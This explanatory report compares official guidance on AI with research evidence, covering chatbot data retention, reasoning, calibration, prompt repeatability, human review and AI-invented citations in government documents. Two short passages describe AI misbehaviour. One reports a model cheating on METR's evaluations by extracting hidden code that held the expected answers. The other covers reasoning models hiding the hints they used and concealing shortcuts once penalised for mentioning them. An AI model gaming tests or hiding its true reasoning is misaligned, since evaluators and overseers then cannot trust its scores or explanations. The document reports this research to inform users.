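The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary advises judges not to enter anything into a public chatbot that is not already public, and to see whatever they type "as being published to all the world". This advice is in the October 2025 edition of its guidance, which followed editions in December 2023 and April 2025. The cover is dated 8 October, but UK Human Rights Blog's *The Latest Judicial Guidance on AI* (2025) gives the date as 31 October. The publishers of the guidance announced the edition as offering further advice on confidentiality (*Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 2025).

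This rule is prudent whatever happens inside a chatbot. But the guidance justifies it with the factual claim that public chatbots "remember every question that you ask them" and that the information is then "available to be used to respond to queries from other users". This conflates storage, training and disclosure, which are separate events with different likelihoods.

Storage is the most likely way for conversations to become public. The company that runs a chatbot usually keeps them for some time, and its employees, a hacker or a court order could make them public. But "every question" is too strong, because the next paragraph of the guidance tells judges to disable the chat history where they can, and says the company will then permanently delete the conversations after 30 days.

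A model's parameters stay fixed while people use it, so any training on their queries happens later, if at all. The NCSC's *ChatGPT and large language models* made this point in March 2023, but warned that the provider could see and store queries and would almost certainly use them to develop its service. The judicial guidance itself notes that turning off chat history should keep a user's data out of training.

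For the text to reach another user, a later model would also have to learn it well enough to reproduce it, and somebody would have to enter a prompt that brought it out. Models memorise some passages, most readily those that occur many times in the training data, so they are unlikely to memorise a paragraph that a judge typed once, though they could. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial Intelligence Large Language Models* describes the risk accurately when it warns that there is "no guarantee" that a later user won't receive the information.

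The claim therefore misdescribes how chatbots handle questions, although the risk behind it is real. Until something goes wrong, a judge who believes it will behave as safely as one who does not. If a clerk pastes a witness's address into a chatbot by mistake, the clerk can still limit the damage by deleting the conversation and asking the company to erase its copy. But a clerk who thought the chatbot was already giving the address to other users might see no point in trying. The guidance reduces this danger by telling staff to report such mistakes to their leadership judge and the Judicial Office.

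The advice that lawyers should treat anything they upload to an AI tool as published can also turn into a legal finding. In *Munir*, the tribunal held that a lawyer who uploads confidential documents to ChatGPT or a similar tool has made them public, which breaches client confidentiality and waives legal privilege, the right to keep communications with a lawyer from the other side. Although the advice protects clients, the finding can harm them, because their opponents may argue that the documents are no longer privileged.

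The tribunal and the judicial guidance both treat giving a document to a company as if it were publishing it, though nothing shows that the tribunal took the idea from the guidance. In *When You Upload, What Have You Disclosed?*, the barrister Peter Fields argues that lawyers should read the ruling differently because of what actually happens to an uploaded document. The point about confidentiality still holds despite the error, because a solicitor who gives a client's papers to an outside company without permission may breach the duty of confidentiality even if nobody else ever sees them.

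### When simplifying is justified

Writers of guidance have good reasons to simplify. A judge between hearings needs a rule, and a rule with conditions encourages readers to make exceptions. A busy reader who is told that a chatbot will probably not repeat a name may decide to enter one. Blunt rules also last longer, because companies change how long they keep conversations and which settings control training, but "assume it is public" remains safe advice. Detail can also mislead. An official who learned about sampling and remembered only that the answers are random might give up a tool that usually works well.

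These are reasons to leave things out, and they do not justify giving a wrong explanation. The judicial guidance could have told judges to treat what they type as published and stopped there. A correct explanation need not be longer, either. The Playbook takes 48 words to describe how an LLM answers a prompt, and this sentence takes 31:

An LLM produces its answer one word or part of a word at a time, usually by random choice among the more likely options, so the same question can get different answers.

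The judicial guidance takes 50 words to explain what chatbots remember. The facts and the rule fit into 37:

> The company that runs a public chatbot may keep what you type, let its staff read it and use it to train later models, which might repeat it. It is therefore safest to type in only what is already public.

Both sentences are still simplifications. The first omits temperature and beam search, and the second omits the settings that can keep conversations out of training. An official who knew only the first sentence would still expect a different answer when asking the same question again. A clerk who knew only the second would know which company to contact after a mistake.

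## Claims about ability and reliability, compared with experiments

An official can understand how a language model produces text and still misjudge how much it can do or how far to rely on it. Official explainers make separate claims about ability and reliability, and researchers have tested several of these claims.

| Claim | Source | Compared with the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems "currently lack reasoning" | UK Government | Understates AI; disputable in 2025, outdated in 2026 |
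| Models cannot tell whether their output is accurate | Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology | Understates AI, though the warning is sound |
| Tested prompts help to give "repeatable results" | Government Analysis Function | Overstates reliability |
| A human check makes use safe | Implied by much of the guidance | Overstates the protection |
| A model's written reasoning explains its answer | Chief Digital and AI Office | Overstates how open to inspection AI is |

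### Whether AI systems lack reasoning

The UK Government tells officials in the first principle of its Playbook that AI systems "currently lack reasoning and contextual awareness". A later passage describes AI agents as "capable of understanding their environment" and choosing tools to suit it, which would be hard without some awareness of context. The Playbook acknowledges in its list of limitations that some systems appear to reason, but adds that they are not sentient. Sentience is a separate matter because it is the capacity to feel, which a chess program doesn't need to plan ten moves ahead. In their 2026 guidance on agents, six security agencies led by the Australian Signals Directorate write that agents can "independently reason, plan and take actions".

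Part of this disagreement is about what "reasoning" means. Some people reserve the word for something that resembles human thought, while others use it for working through intermediate steps to solve an unfamiliar problem. An official deciding whether to give a system a task needs the second meaning, because researchers can measure that ability and it predicts what the system will be able to do.

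Results from 2026 leave little doubt that AI models can do difficult mathematics. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems. The model also scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, in which a system has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. It helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, and it could not have memorised those solutions because nobody had found them before.

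For software, the best-known measure is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to complete a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. In a simple form, the chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t* is

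1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon. It measures how difficult a task the agent can handle, and the agent itself usually finishes much faster than a person would.

| Model | 50 per cent time horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | About 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours | Cotra |
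| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | Cotra |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 hours to more than 270 | eWeek |

METR added GPT-5 to its chart in August 2025. The two Claude figures come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought this prediction was much too conservative. The estimates for recent models are rough because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge them; the 95 per cent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

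The range for GPT-5.6 Sol instead depends on how cheating is scored. METR (2026) found that this model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports a time horizon of 11.3 hours if such attempts count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable on that set of tasks, so only the lower figure is very informative. That figure is still longer than a working day, and finding a hidden answer also requires some planning.

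Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, rechecked the measure with data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. For AI, tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard as tasks that take them 30 minutes. So a rise in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is a much smaller improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. This casts more doubt on the early part of the trend than on the recent part.

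*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

The same update shows where models still fall short. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects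 of an employee. Developers can train a model intensively on work that a computer can mark, such as code and mathematics, but they have no comparable way to mark advice to a minister.

The Playbook's claim was already disputable when the Playbook appeared in February 2025, because reasoning models, which write out their working before answering, were on the market. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration on several measures of ability, which seemed to begin with the release of these models in 2024. At the time, the claim could be defended on the grounds that the ordinary chatbots most officials used still made elementary mistakes in logic, but that defence no longer works. An official who believes the claim today may turn down a tool that could do the job or, more seriously, connect an agent to a payment system on the assumption that it could never get around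 a restriction.

### Whether a model can tell when it is wrong

The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) writes that language models are "unable to identify if the phrases they generate make sense or are accurate". Research supports a weaker claim, that models have some information about their own accuracy but often don't use it.

Researchers test whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, which is called calibration. When a well-calibrated model gives answers an 80 per cent chance of being right, about 80 per cent of them are right. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews earlier research and reports that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, and can evaluate their own answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that a model's internal activity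 also helps to predict whether a statement is true.

However, *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) says that models systematically overestimate how likely they are to be right. The findings are compatible, since a model may rank four given options sensibly and still be too sure of an answer it has to compose.

Kalai and colleagues give a simple example of the failure. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered in all three attempts, giving a different wrong date each time. Researchers have used this kind of inconsistency to detect hallucinations.

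Kalai and colleagues trace the problem to both stages of training. In the first pass over text, a model can learn spelling well, because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none. To show what follows from this, the researchers compare writing a true statement with the easier task of sorting statements into true and false, when half of them are true. They prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error) − (valid answers ÷ possible errors) − δ,

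where δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. Take a model that must name a birthday and has no idea which date is right. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, and the model sorts no better than a coin toss, so its sorting error is one half. If δ is zero, the formula gives 1 − 1/364, which means the model will be wrong at least 99.7 per cent of the time. That is also how often a random guess would be wrong.

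A related result covers facts that the training text mentions only once. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear exactly once, a model that has completed only this first stage of training should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. This holds even if every sentence in the training text is true, so removing biased and outdated data, the other causes POST names, would not prevent these errors.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests of AI discourage it. They give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues want the makers of the main tests to change the scoring. If a wrong answer lost three points, for example, a guess with a chance *p* of being right would earn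 *p* − 3(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 75 per cent. Human raters may make the problem worse. The review of fundamental limits says that they often prefer confident, fluent answers, and that models learn to give them.

Some theorists argue that no language model can be free of hallucination. The review in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* describes a proof of this for all possible inputs. The proof does not establish how often a model will err on the questions a department asks. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that always answered "I don't know" would make no false statements. Such a model would be useless, but in practice a supplier can choose how readily its system declines to answer.

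POST's warning is still valid, because a reader cannot tell whether a statement is true by how confident it sounds. But an official who took the warning literally would have no reason to ask whether a tool can decline to answer, or whether the supplier has compared the tool's confidence scores with its mistakes.

### Whether tested prompts give repeatable results

The Government Analysis Function offers civil servants a library of "tested" prompts to help them get "precise and repeatable results", but does not describe the tests. The prompts are long instructions for writing award nominations, and the first has the model score a piece of work out of ten against every award category. Running it twice might give a seven and then an eight, which matters little for an award. But departments also use models to sort letters, consultation responses and parliamentary questions, where a changed answer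 can alter a published figure.

Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, tested how much such results change. The test used 1,200 questions that MPs put to the Prime Minister between 1997 and 2008, which human coders had already sorted into 21 policy topics. Yorke asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to assign each question one of those topics, and counted a label as accurate if it matched the human one.

The standard setup gave the model a description of every topic, a rule for choosing between them and six worked examples. The temperature was zero, so the model should always have chosen the most likely token. Yorke ran this setup five times without changing anything. On average, any two runs disagreed on 2.78 per cent of the labels, and 65 questions, or 5.42 per cent, changed label at least once. A likely cause is rounding in the provider's calculations, which can change which token ranks first when two are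 almost equally probable. At the same rate, if a department sorted 10,000 letters five times, about 540 would change category at least once.

Yorke then compared eight setups that a department might reasonably choose. One left out the examples, another asked the model to reason step by step, and another told it which period the questions came from. Accuracy varied only from 68.2 to 70.3 per cent, and none of the differences was statistically significant. A manager comparing only those scores would have missed that 24.3 per cent of the questions got different labels depending on the setup.

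| Result across the eight setups | Questions |
|---|---|
| All gave the same label, which matched the human one | 717 |
| All gave the same label, which differed from the human one | 191 |
| Labels varied, and some matched the human one | 215 |
| Labels varied, and none matched the human one | 76 |
| Total with complete results | 1,199 |

The 191 questions in the second row show why agreement is poor evidence of accuracy. All eight setups used the same model, so they could make the same mistake. In some cases the human coders may have been wrong, or two labels may have been equally good. In 2006 an MP asked for help for women facing violence from their partners and described a refuge that was running out of money. The human coders and five of the setups filed the question under law and crime, while the other three setups chose social welfare.

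The table also shows that a department could raise its reported accuracy, without improving its system, by dropping every question on which the setups disagreed. The standard setup would then be right on 717 of the remaining 908 questions, or 79.0 per cent, compared with 69.6 per cent on the full set. This would also remove half of the questions about public lands, so the higher score would be for a different mix of topics.

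The five topics MPs asked about most were the same under every setup. But under three of the eight setups, international affairs overtook government operations as the largest topic, which didn't happen in any of the five unchanged runs. A headline about Parliament's main concern could therefore depend on how an analyst worded the prompt.

The experiment covers only one task and one model from 2024, and newer models may be more consistent. Yorke ran the eight setups in April 2026 and the five repeats in September, and OpenAI may have changed the model in between, which could explain some of the difference between the setups and the repeats. The experiment began with 17 setups, but most of the results were lost when the cloud storage holding them was deleted. It still contradicts a general promise of repeatable results, since the standard setup used clear definitions, worked examples and the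 most predictable setting available.

Yorke also examined whether official documents call for checks that would reveal such variation. The sample contained 19 British and 18 EU documents that were current in October 2026. Yorke treated a document as current if it carried no withdrawal notice, so the sample includes the Playbook. With help from an AI assistant, Yorke sorted passages by who decides on the use of AI, who tests it, how bodies work together and who answers for the results. Yorke checked every entry against the source, but no second person coded the texts independently, so it is hard to know how far the results depend on one reader's judgement.

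Both groups of documents say organisations should test AI before use, monitor it and involve people when the stakes are high, but they mostly leave them to decide what to measure and what counts as a pass. A British guide for public auditors recommends running the same prompt several times, and a British testing framework recommends looking for inconsistent answers to similar prompts, but neither says how much inconsistency is acceptable. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to perform consistently but doesn't specify how to measure this. Yorke found no passage that specifically addressed the effect of dropping disputed cases.

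The testing framework's example pass mark requires reviewers to find more than 80 per cent of sampled outputs acceptable. Yorke's standard setup would have fallen well short of that mark on the full set of questions, but only one percentage point short with the disputed questions removed. A department that reports a score therefore also needs to report which questions it excluded.

The British documents mainly make public bodies responsible for testing their own use of AI, while the EU places many of the testing duties on whoever provides the system. A public body that builds a classifier on a commercial model can itself count as the provider under the EU rules. British bodies may know less about what they are testing, because the official transparency template lets them leave the model's specification blank for some off-the-shelf products. The British documents seldom specify what should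 happen if a tool fails a check, whereas the AI Act requires an organisation using a high-risk system to suspend it in certain circumstances. Yorke studied only what the documents require, so the comparison does not show whether organisations on either side do the checks.

### Whether a human check makes use safe

Few official documents claim outright that human review makes AI safe, but many of their instructions depend on that being true. The UK Government tells departments to make sure that "humans validate any high-risk decisions influenced by AI". This protects the public only if mistakes reach a reviewer and the reviewer notices them.

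Experiments show that even experts are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite reasons for doubt. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assess breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from over 80 per cent to under 50 per cent, and would probably have avoided many of these mistakes without the suggestion.

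Evidence from public administration is more mixed. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. This suggests that they did not give algorithms special trust, but they could still have trusted them too much, since people can also trust a human adviser too much. The civil servants took part shortly after a national scandal over an algorithm used in childcare benefits, which may have made them unusually wary.

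In a 2022 article that Yorke cites, the researcher Ben Green argues that policies requiring human oversight often rest on untested assumptions about what reviewers can do. Departments could test their reviewers by planting known errors among the outputs and counting how many they catch. The British testing framework suggests a similar check of whether users without technical training can spot hallucinations and bias.

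Yorke's experiment is relevant to the other condition, whether mistakes reach a reviewer. The Government Digital Service's *AI Insights* describes sending reviewers only the uncertain outputs, because they cannot read everything. Yorke applied a rule of this kind to all eight setups, sending a label to a person if the model's probability for it, as extracted by a program, was below 0.99. The share of labels sent for review ranged from 0.9 to 41.0 per cent.

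| | Standard setup | Step-by-step setup |
|---|---|---|
| Labels sent for review | 36.0% (about 432) | 0.9% (about 11) |
| Accuracy of the remaining labels | 83.6% | 68.7% |
| Remaining labels that differ from the human ones | About 126 | About 372 |

Under the standard setup, the rule sent about two-thirds of the apparent errors to a person, who would also have had to read nearly 200 correct labels. Under the step-by-step setup, it sent almost nothing to a reviewer, yet both systems would have satisfied a policy requiring that "a human reviews uncertain outputs".

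The step-by-step figure may partly reflect a technical fault. When a model writes out its reasoning first, the program may read the probability at a point before the final answer. The score is then a poor measure of how sure the model was of its label. Yorke states this limitation and did not measure what reviewers would have decided. A department could have the same fault in its own system and see only a short review queue, which would look like a good result.

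An official can test the rule by hand-checking a random sample of the outputs it did not flag. If about 30 per cent are wrong, as in the step-by-step setup, the rule is not finding the errors. The UK Government's requirement that humans validate high-risk decisions avoids this problem because it selects cases by what is at stake rather than by the model's confidence. It still relies on reviewers being able to disagree with what they read.

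### Whether written reasoning explains the answer

In its entry on chain-of-thought prompting, the Chief Digital and AI Office writes that a model asked to "think step by step" produces intermediate steps that "constitute a human-interpretable explanation". The office took the entry from a prompt-writing website in April 2023. People can interpret the steps because they are in ordinary language, but the steps explain the answer only if they are faithful, meaning that they reflect what actually led the model to it.

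Researchers test whether a model explains its answers faithfully by asking it a multiple-choice question, then asking again with an added hint that an expert favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint presumably caused the change, and a faithful explanation would mention it. In experiments published in 2025, reasoning models often switched without mentioning the hint and wrote a plausible argument for C. Other work that year found that a model penalised for writing about its shortcuts could stop mentioning them but keep using them.

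Research in 2026 has given further reasons for caution. Newer models solve more hard problems without writing out any steps, and they are better at controlling what their steps show when asked to. The steps are still useful evidence. When a model needs to write out a long calculation, the text will usually show where it went wrong, and evaluators also check the text for signs of cheating. METR had access to the raw chain of thought when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, but customers of commercial services often see only a summary, which is further removed from whatever produced the answer.

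The defence lexicon also says that chain-of-thought prompting improves performance on several tasks. It does so on many problems in mathematics and logic, but it made no significant difference in Yorke's experiment. The step-by-step setup matched the human labels on 68.5 per cent of questions, compared with 69.6 per cent for the standard setup.

Suppose a model recommends refusing a grant and writes that the applicant's accounts were incomplete. An official may copy this into the refusal letter as the reason, but the model may have responded to something else in the file, such as a note that an earlier application had failed. Rereading the model's explanation would not reveal this. The official can check whether the accounts are incomplete, then remove the note and see whether the recommendation changes. Because the same prompt can give different answers, the official should run it several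 times with and without the note before deciding whether the note mattered.

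## What officials know about AI and how they use it

An official explainer helps only if officials read it, remember it and act on it. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 show that AI has become common in public offices, but they contain little information on what its users know about it.

### How many public servants use AI

*Adopt, Innovate, Transform* (Otto and Donaghy, 2026) reports a survey of 2,067 members of the FDA, a British trade union for managers and professionals in public service. Nearly two-thirds had used AI personally. This probably overstates use across the civil service, because junior staff were less likely to use AI and the sample was senior. Of the 1,478 respondents listed under a grade, 1,141 were middle managers or above (Grade 7 and higher).

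Makridis's *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector* uses US polling by Gallup but gives no sample size. Public First's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026) covers ten countries and was sponsored by Google, which sells AI to governments. Two other surveys are narrower. The Irish Times' *Use of artificial intelligence among senior civil servants ‘increasingly common’* (2026) covers members of an Irish union, and Global Government Forum's *GenAI on the rise* (2025) covers British staff in finance, transformation and digital jobs.

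| Survey | Respondents | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otto and Donaghy | 2,067 UK union members, August–September 2025 | Have used AI personally | 63% |
| Makridis | US public-sector employees, last quarter of 2025 | At least a few times a year | 43% |
| Makridis | The same | Daily or several times a week | 21% |
| The Irish Times | Almost half of a union's 4,500 senior civil servants | At least weekly | Almost half |
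| Public First | 3,335 public servants in ten countries | Now use AI | 74% |
| Global Government Forum | UK finance, transformation and digital staff | Generative AI in day-to-day work | More than half |

Much of the spread comes from differences in question wording. Someone who asked a chatbot three questions last year counts as a user in the first American row but not in the Irish one. The trend within a single survey is more reliable. Gallup's American figure rose from 17 per cent in mid-2023 to 43 per cent at the end of 2025.

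Nine in ten of the British managers who had encountered AI at work described only basic, personal uses, most commonly processing documents and information. Even basic use requires some understanding of AI, because a model may leave things out or make things up when it writes a summary or a list of references.

More than 40 per cent of respondents to the Global Government Forum survey had encountered errors caused by generative AI. In Otto and Donaghy's study, only 3 per cent of the 1,087 people who explained their concerns about AI described something that had gone wrong, usually a hallucination that somebody had failed to spot. One respondent had returned AI-generated text to a colleague who had clearly not read it in full. Some difference between the two figures is to be expected, because people writing freely about their worries need not list every mistake they have seen, and neither figure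 includes mistakes that went unnoticed.

### Rules, confidence and unapproved tools

None of these surveys reports how many officials have read a particular explainer, such as the UK Government's Playbook. The closest measures are of whether officials find their organisation's AI rules or strategy clear. In Singapore, which Public First ranks among the most advanced adopters, 73 per cent said they were clear about what they could and could not use AI for, and 58 per cent said they knew exactly whom to ask about a problem. In the United States, 37 per cent of public employees told Gallup that their organisation had a clear AI strategy, compared with 53 per cent in the private sector. These answers are self-reported, so they don't show whether officials understand the rules correctly.

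When British managers were asked what would make them more likely to introduce AI tools in their team, 75 per cent chose the right training in technology and 71 per cent chose clearer rules and guidance. One manager had not come across any official training on which uses of AI were acceptable, although the Playbook had been online for six months. Another recalled that the first message from senior staff was not to use AI, and that nobody clearly explained when this changed.

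Public First reports that 91 per cent of public servants feel confident using AI where guidance and support are clear, against 45 per cent where they are weak. Workplaces count as well supported partly because their staff feel confident that their use of AI is permitted and appropriate, so some of the gap comes from how support was measured. People who already know AI well may also find the rules easier to follow, so the figures don't show that clear guidance doubles confidence.

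Estimates of unapproved use are even rougher. Thomson Reuters found in 2026 that about 27 per cent of government professionals admitted to using AI tools their organisation had not approved, compared with 34 per cent of professionals across all industries. People have reason to under-report this. In *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?* (Bowie, 2026), a senior official speaking under a pseudonym says that many civil servants use ChatGPT on their own phones. The Joint Research Centre's *GenAI in EU public administrations* (2026), a study by the European Commission's research service based on 31 interviews, also describes informal use of commercial tools.

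A better explanation of the risks might not stop this, because the cause is often poor access to approved tools. Among enthusiastic AI users in workplaces with few such tools, 64 per cent told Public First that they used personal logins, and 70 per cent said they had used AI for work without their manager knowing. One of the British managers admitted using a personal device to review evidence because the official tools were "not sufficient". The manager seems to have known the rule but judged the work more important.

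### What the British training programme measured

The UK's main attempt to teach its officials about AI was "AI for All", the 2025 edition of One Big Thing, an annual training programme for the whole civil service. According to Modern Civil Service's *One Big Thing 'AI for All' is live* (2025), the course had four 15-minute modules, followed by activities that each department ran itself. The stated reason for the course was that only 28 per cent of civil servants felt confident using AI at work.

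Modern Civil Service's *One Big Thing* page offered staff either the hour of online learning or a version tailored by their department, so the total of over 221,000 that Lloyd gave Parliament may combine people who had quite different lessons. The total counts people who "took part", which might mean finishing everything or opening the first module. Lloyd also told Parliament that the programme "gave staff the skills to use AI responsibly", but a count of participants is not evidence that they gained those skills.

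The Cabinet Office published an evaluation of the previous year's programme, which was on innovation, and reported that 161,152 civil servants completed its main course. It does not appear to have published an evaluation or a completion figure for AI for All.

The staff surveys do not fill the gap. Otto and Donaghy found that only 27 per cent felt their employer had helped them develop the AI skills they needed, but they finished their fieldwork in September 2025, a month before the training began, so this finding is not evidence against the training. The autumn 2025 Civil Service People Survey had two questions on AI, both new. Dunton (2026) reports in *People Survey 2025* that about a quarter of respondents said AI saved them an hour a week. In response to the other question, 71 per cent said they expected AI to change their job significantly within five years. The survey could easily have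 included a third question, on whether a fluent answer is likely to be true.

The Ministry of Defence went further in tailoring its training to learners. *Breaking down barriers* (2026), a Civil Service World article written by the supplier Capita, describes how the ministry trained 5,000 people in five months and sorted learners into five types, or "personas". These personas, which apply only to this ministry, helped it decide who should take which course. They did not measure what learners understood at the end.

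Larger programmes elsewhere have mostly measured confidence. Apolitical (2026), a company that trains public servants, says half a million have used its Government AI Campus and 75 per cent report more confidence with AI tools. Reboot Democracy's *From Curiosity to Capability* describes a programme that trained 250,000 American public servants. Its findings on confidence were encouraging, but it is still unclear whether the training affected everyday work.

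Officials' confidence in using AI is a poor guide to how well they understand it, because one can rise while the other falls. An official who spends an hour getting good answers from a chatbot may become more confident and less inclined to check its output. A good course might be designed to lower confidence in some uses, such as asking for legal citations, and raise it in others.

The Government Digital Service (GDS) looked more directly at what officials believe, interviewing civil servants in more than 20 departments over six months. Civil Service World's *'Generative AI is not the solution to every problem'* reports that awareness of AI grew during that time, but that some participants thought of AI mainly as generative AI. GDS (2025) warned that a partial understanding can lead one person to apply AI to almost everything and another to block it altogether. It also suggested that a single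 example or case study can sometimes change someone's attitude. Because these findings come from interviews, they show which misconceptions exist but not how common they are.

### Controlled studies of teaching and warnings

No controlled study seems to have tested whether reading an official explainer changes what officials believe about AI or how they use it. The closest evidence comes from studies of other lessons and of people in other professions.

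*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested an exercise in which people learn about language models by role-playing a model's training. Those who did the exercise averaged 55.22 on an AI literacy questionnaire, about 7 per cent higher than the control group's average of 51.44.

| Part of the questionnaire | Exercise | Control | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data literacy | 5.51 | 4.41 | Yes |
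| Understanding AI concepts | 5.45 | 4.82 | Yes |
| Understanding advantages and disadvantages | 5.78 | 5.48 | Yes |
| Detecting AI | 5.16 | 4.89 | No |
| Recognising persuasion by AI | 5.53 | 5.42 | No |

The exercise raised scores most on how AI works. It made less difference to scores on noticing AI or its influence, a skill closer to what an official needs when reading a draft, and that difference could be due to chance. The categories also resemble those in questionnaires where people rate their own abilities, so part of the gain may again reflect confidence rather than ability. Still, the study shows that researchers can measure the effect of a short lesson against a control group.

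Doctors are a useful comparison for officials because they too are trained, busy and responsible for the result. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) recorded 736 answers that physicians gave first alone and then with a model's advice. Physicians who had been wrong switched to the right answer 64.3 per cent of the time when the model was right. When the physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 51.0 to 78.4), and so gave up a correct answer in roughly a third of these cases.

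References made a large difference. The physicians judged whether each source the model cited supported its answer.

| | No cited source judged supportive | At least one judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted the model's correct advice | 34% | 77% |
| Resisted the model's wrong advice | 92% | 35% |

The researchers did not assign these judgements at random, and physicians who were already persuaded by the answer may have been quicker to see support for it in the source. The citation itself could therefore have a smaller effect than the table suggests. Even so, the finding points to a weakness in the usual warning that AI can be wrong. Officials learn throughout their careers to treat a reference as a sign that somebody has checked the claim, but a model can produce a reference for a false statement as easily as for a true one.

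Explanations placed beside the advice may not help much either. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. This agrees with the laboratory evidence that experts are prone to automation bias. Access to a good tool also doesn't by itself teach people when to rely on it. *AI Consilium* describes a trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 showed no significant improvement in diagnostic reasoning over doctors with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well alone.

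The British government ran a better test in July 2025, when its Evaluation Task Force randomly assigned civil servants either to a course on how to teach evaluation or to a waiting list for it. The outcomes in the *Evaluation Academy final evaluation report* included participants' knowledge, as well as their confidence and professional contacts.

The same design would have suited AI for All. One group could have taken the course in October and another in February, and in between both could have reviewed a briefing that contained an invented reference. If half the untrained staff noticed it, researchers would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 60 per cent among trained staff. Those 800 people would be less than 0.5 per cent of the programme's participants.

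### Invented references in official documents

Without such tests, the most visible evidence of how officials use AI comes from failures. Rest of World collected five cases in which governments, an EU agency or their consultants published references that did not exist or were wrong.

| Document | What was wrong | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte's report for Australia's employment department, 2025 | Errors in footnotes and references; academics also alleged made-up quotations | Corrected version and a partial refund |
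| US "Make America Healthy Again" report, May 2025 | Nonexistent studies, muddled authors and journals, wrong conclusions from real studies | Corrected version within hours |
| Deloitte's health report for Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada | Fake citations | Corrected version |
| Threat report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, 2025 | 26 of 492 footnotes incorrect | The agency admitted the errors |
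| South Africa's draft national AI policy, April 2026 | At least 6 of 67 sources invented | Withdrawn after 17 days |

The evidence that AI was responsible is stronger in some cases than in others. Deloitte confirmed it in Australia, and ENISA admitted that its reports contained AI-hallucinated sources. South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, called unverified AI-generated citations "the most plausible explanation". In the American health report, some web addresses contained "oaicite", a marker often associated with ChatGPT. The White House spoke of "formatting issues".

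A possible sixth case is more recent. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), an unsigned article, reports that a federal judge found the US health department had based its teenage pregnancy policy on citations that do not exist. The fabricated citations appeared where the law required evidence.

Fake references can be hard to recognise. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes how several invented studies in the Canadian report carried the names of real researchers. A reviewer who knew the field would have recognised the names and might have been reassured.

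It is harder to establish that a warning was in force and had reached the people who wrote these documents:

- **Australia and Canada.** Both countries had national guidelines on generative AI by 2024, when Beltran and colleagues compared them. But those were written for government staff, and Deloitte's consultants may never have had to read them. Australia's detailed advice on buying AI came out only in December 2025.
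- **United States.** President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI four months before the health report appeared. Individual departments may have kept their own rules.
- **European Union.** The European Commission's rule against copying chatbot output into public documents, which Weerts found, did not necessarily bind ENISA, a separate agency. Its authors are still unlikely to have been unaware of the danger.
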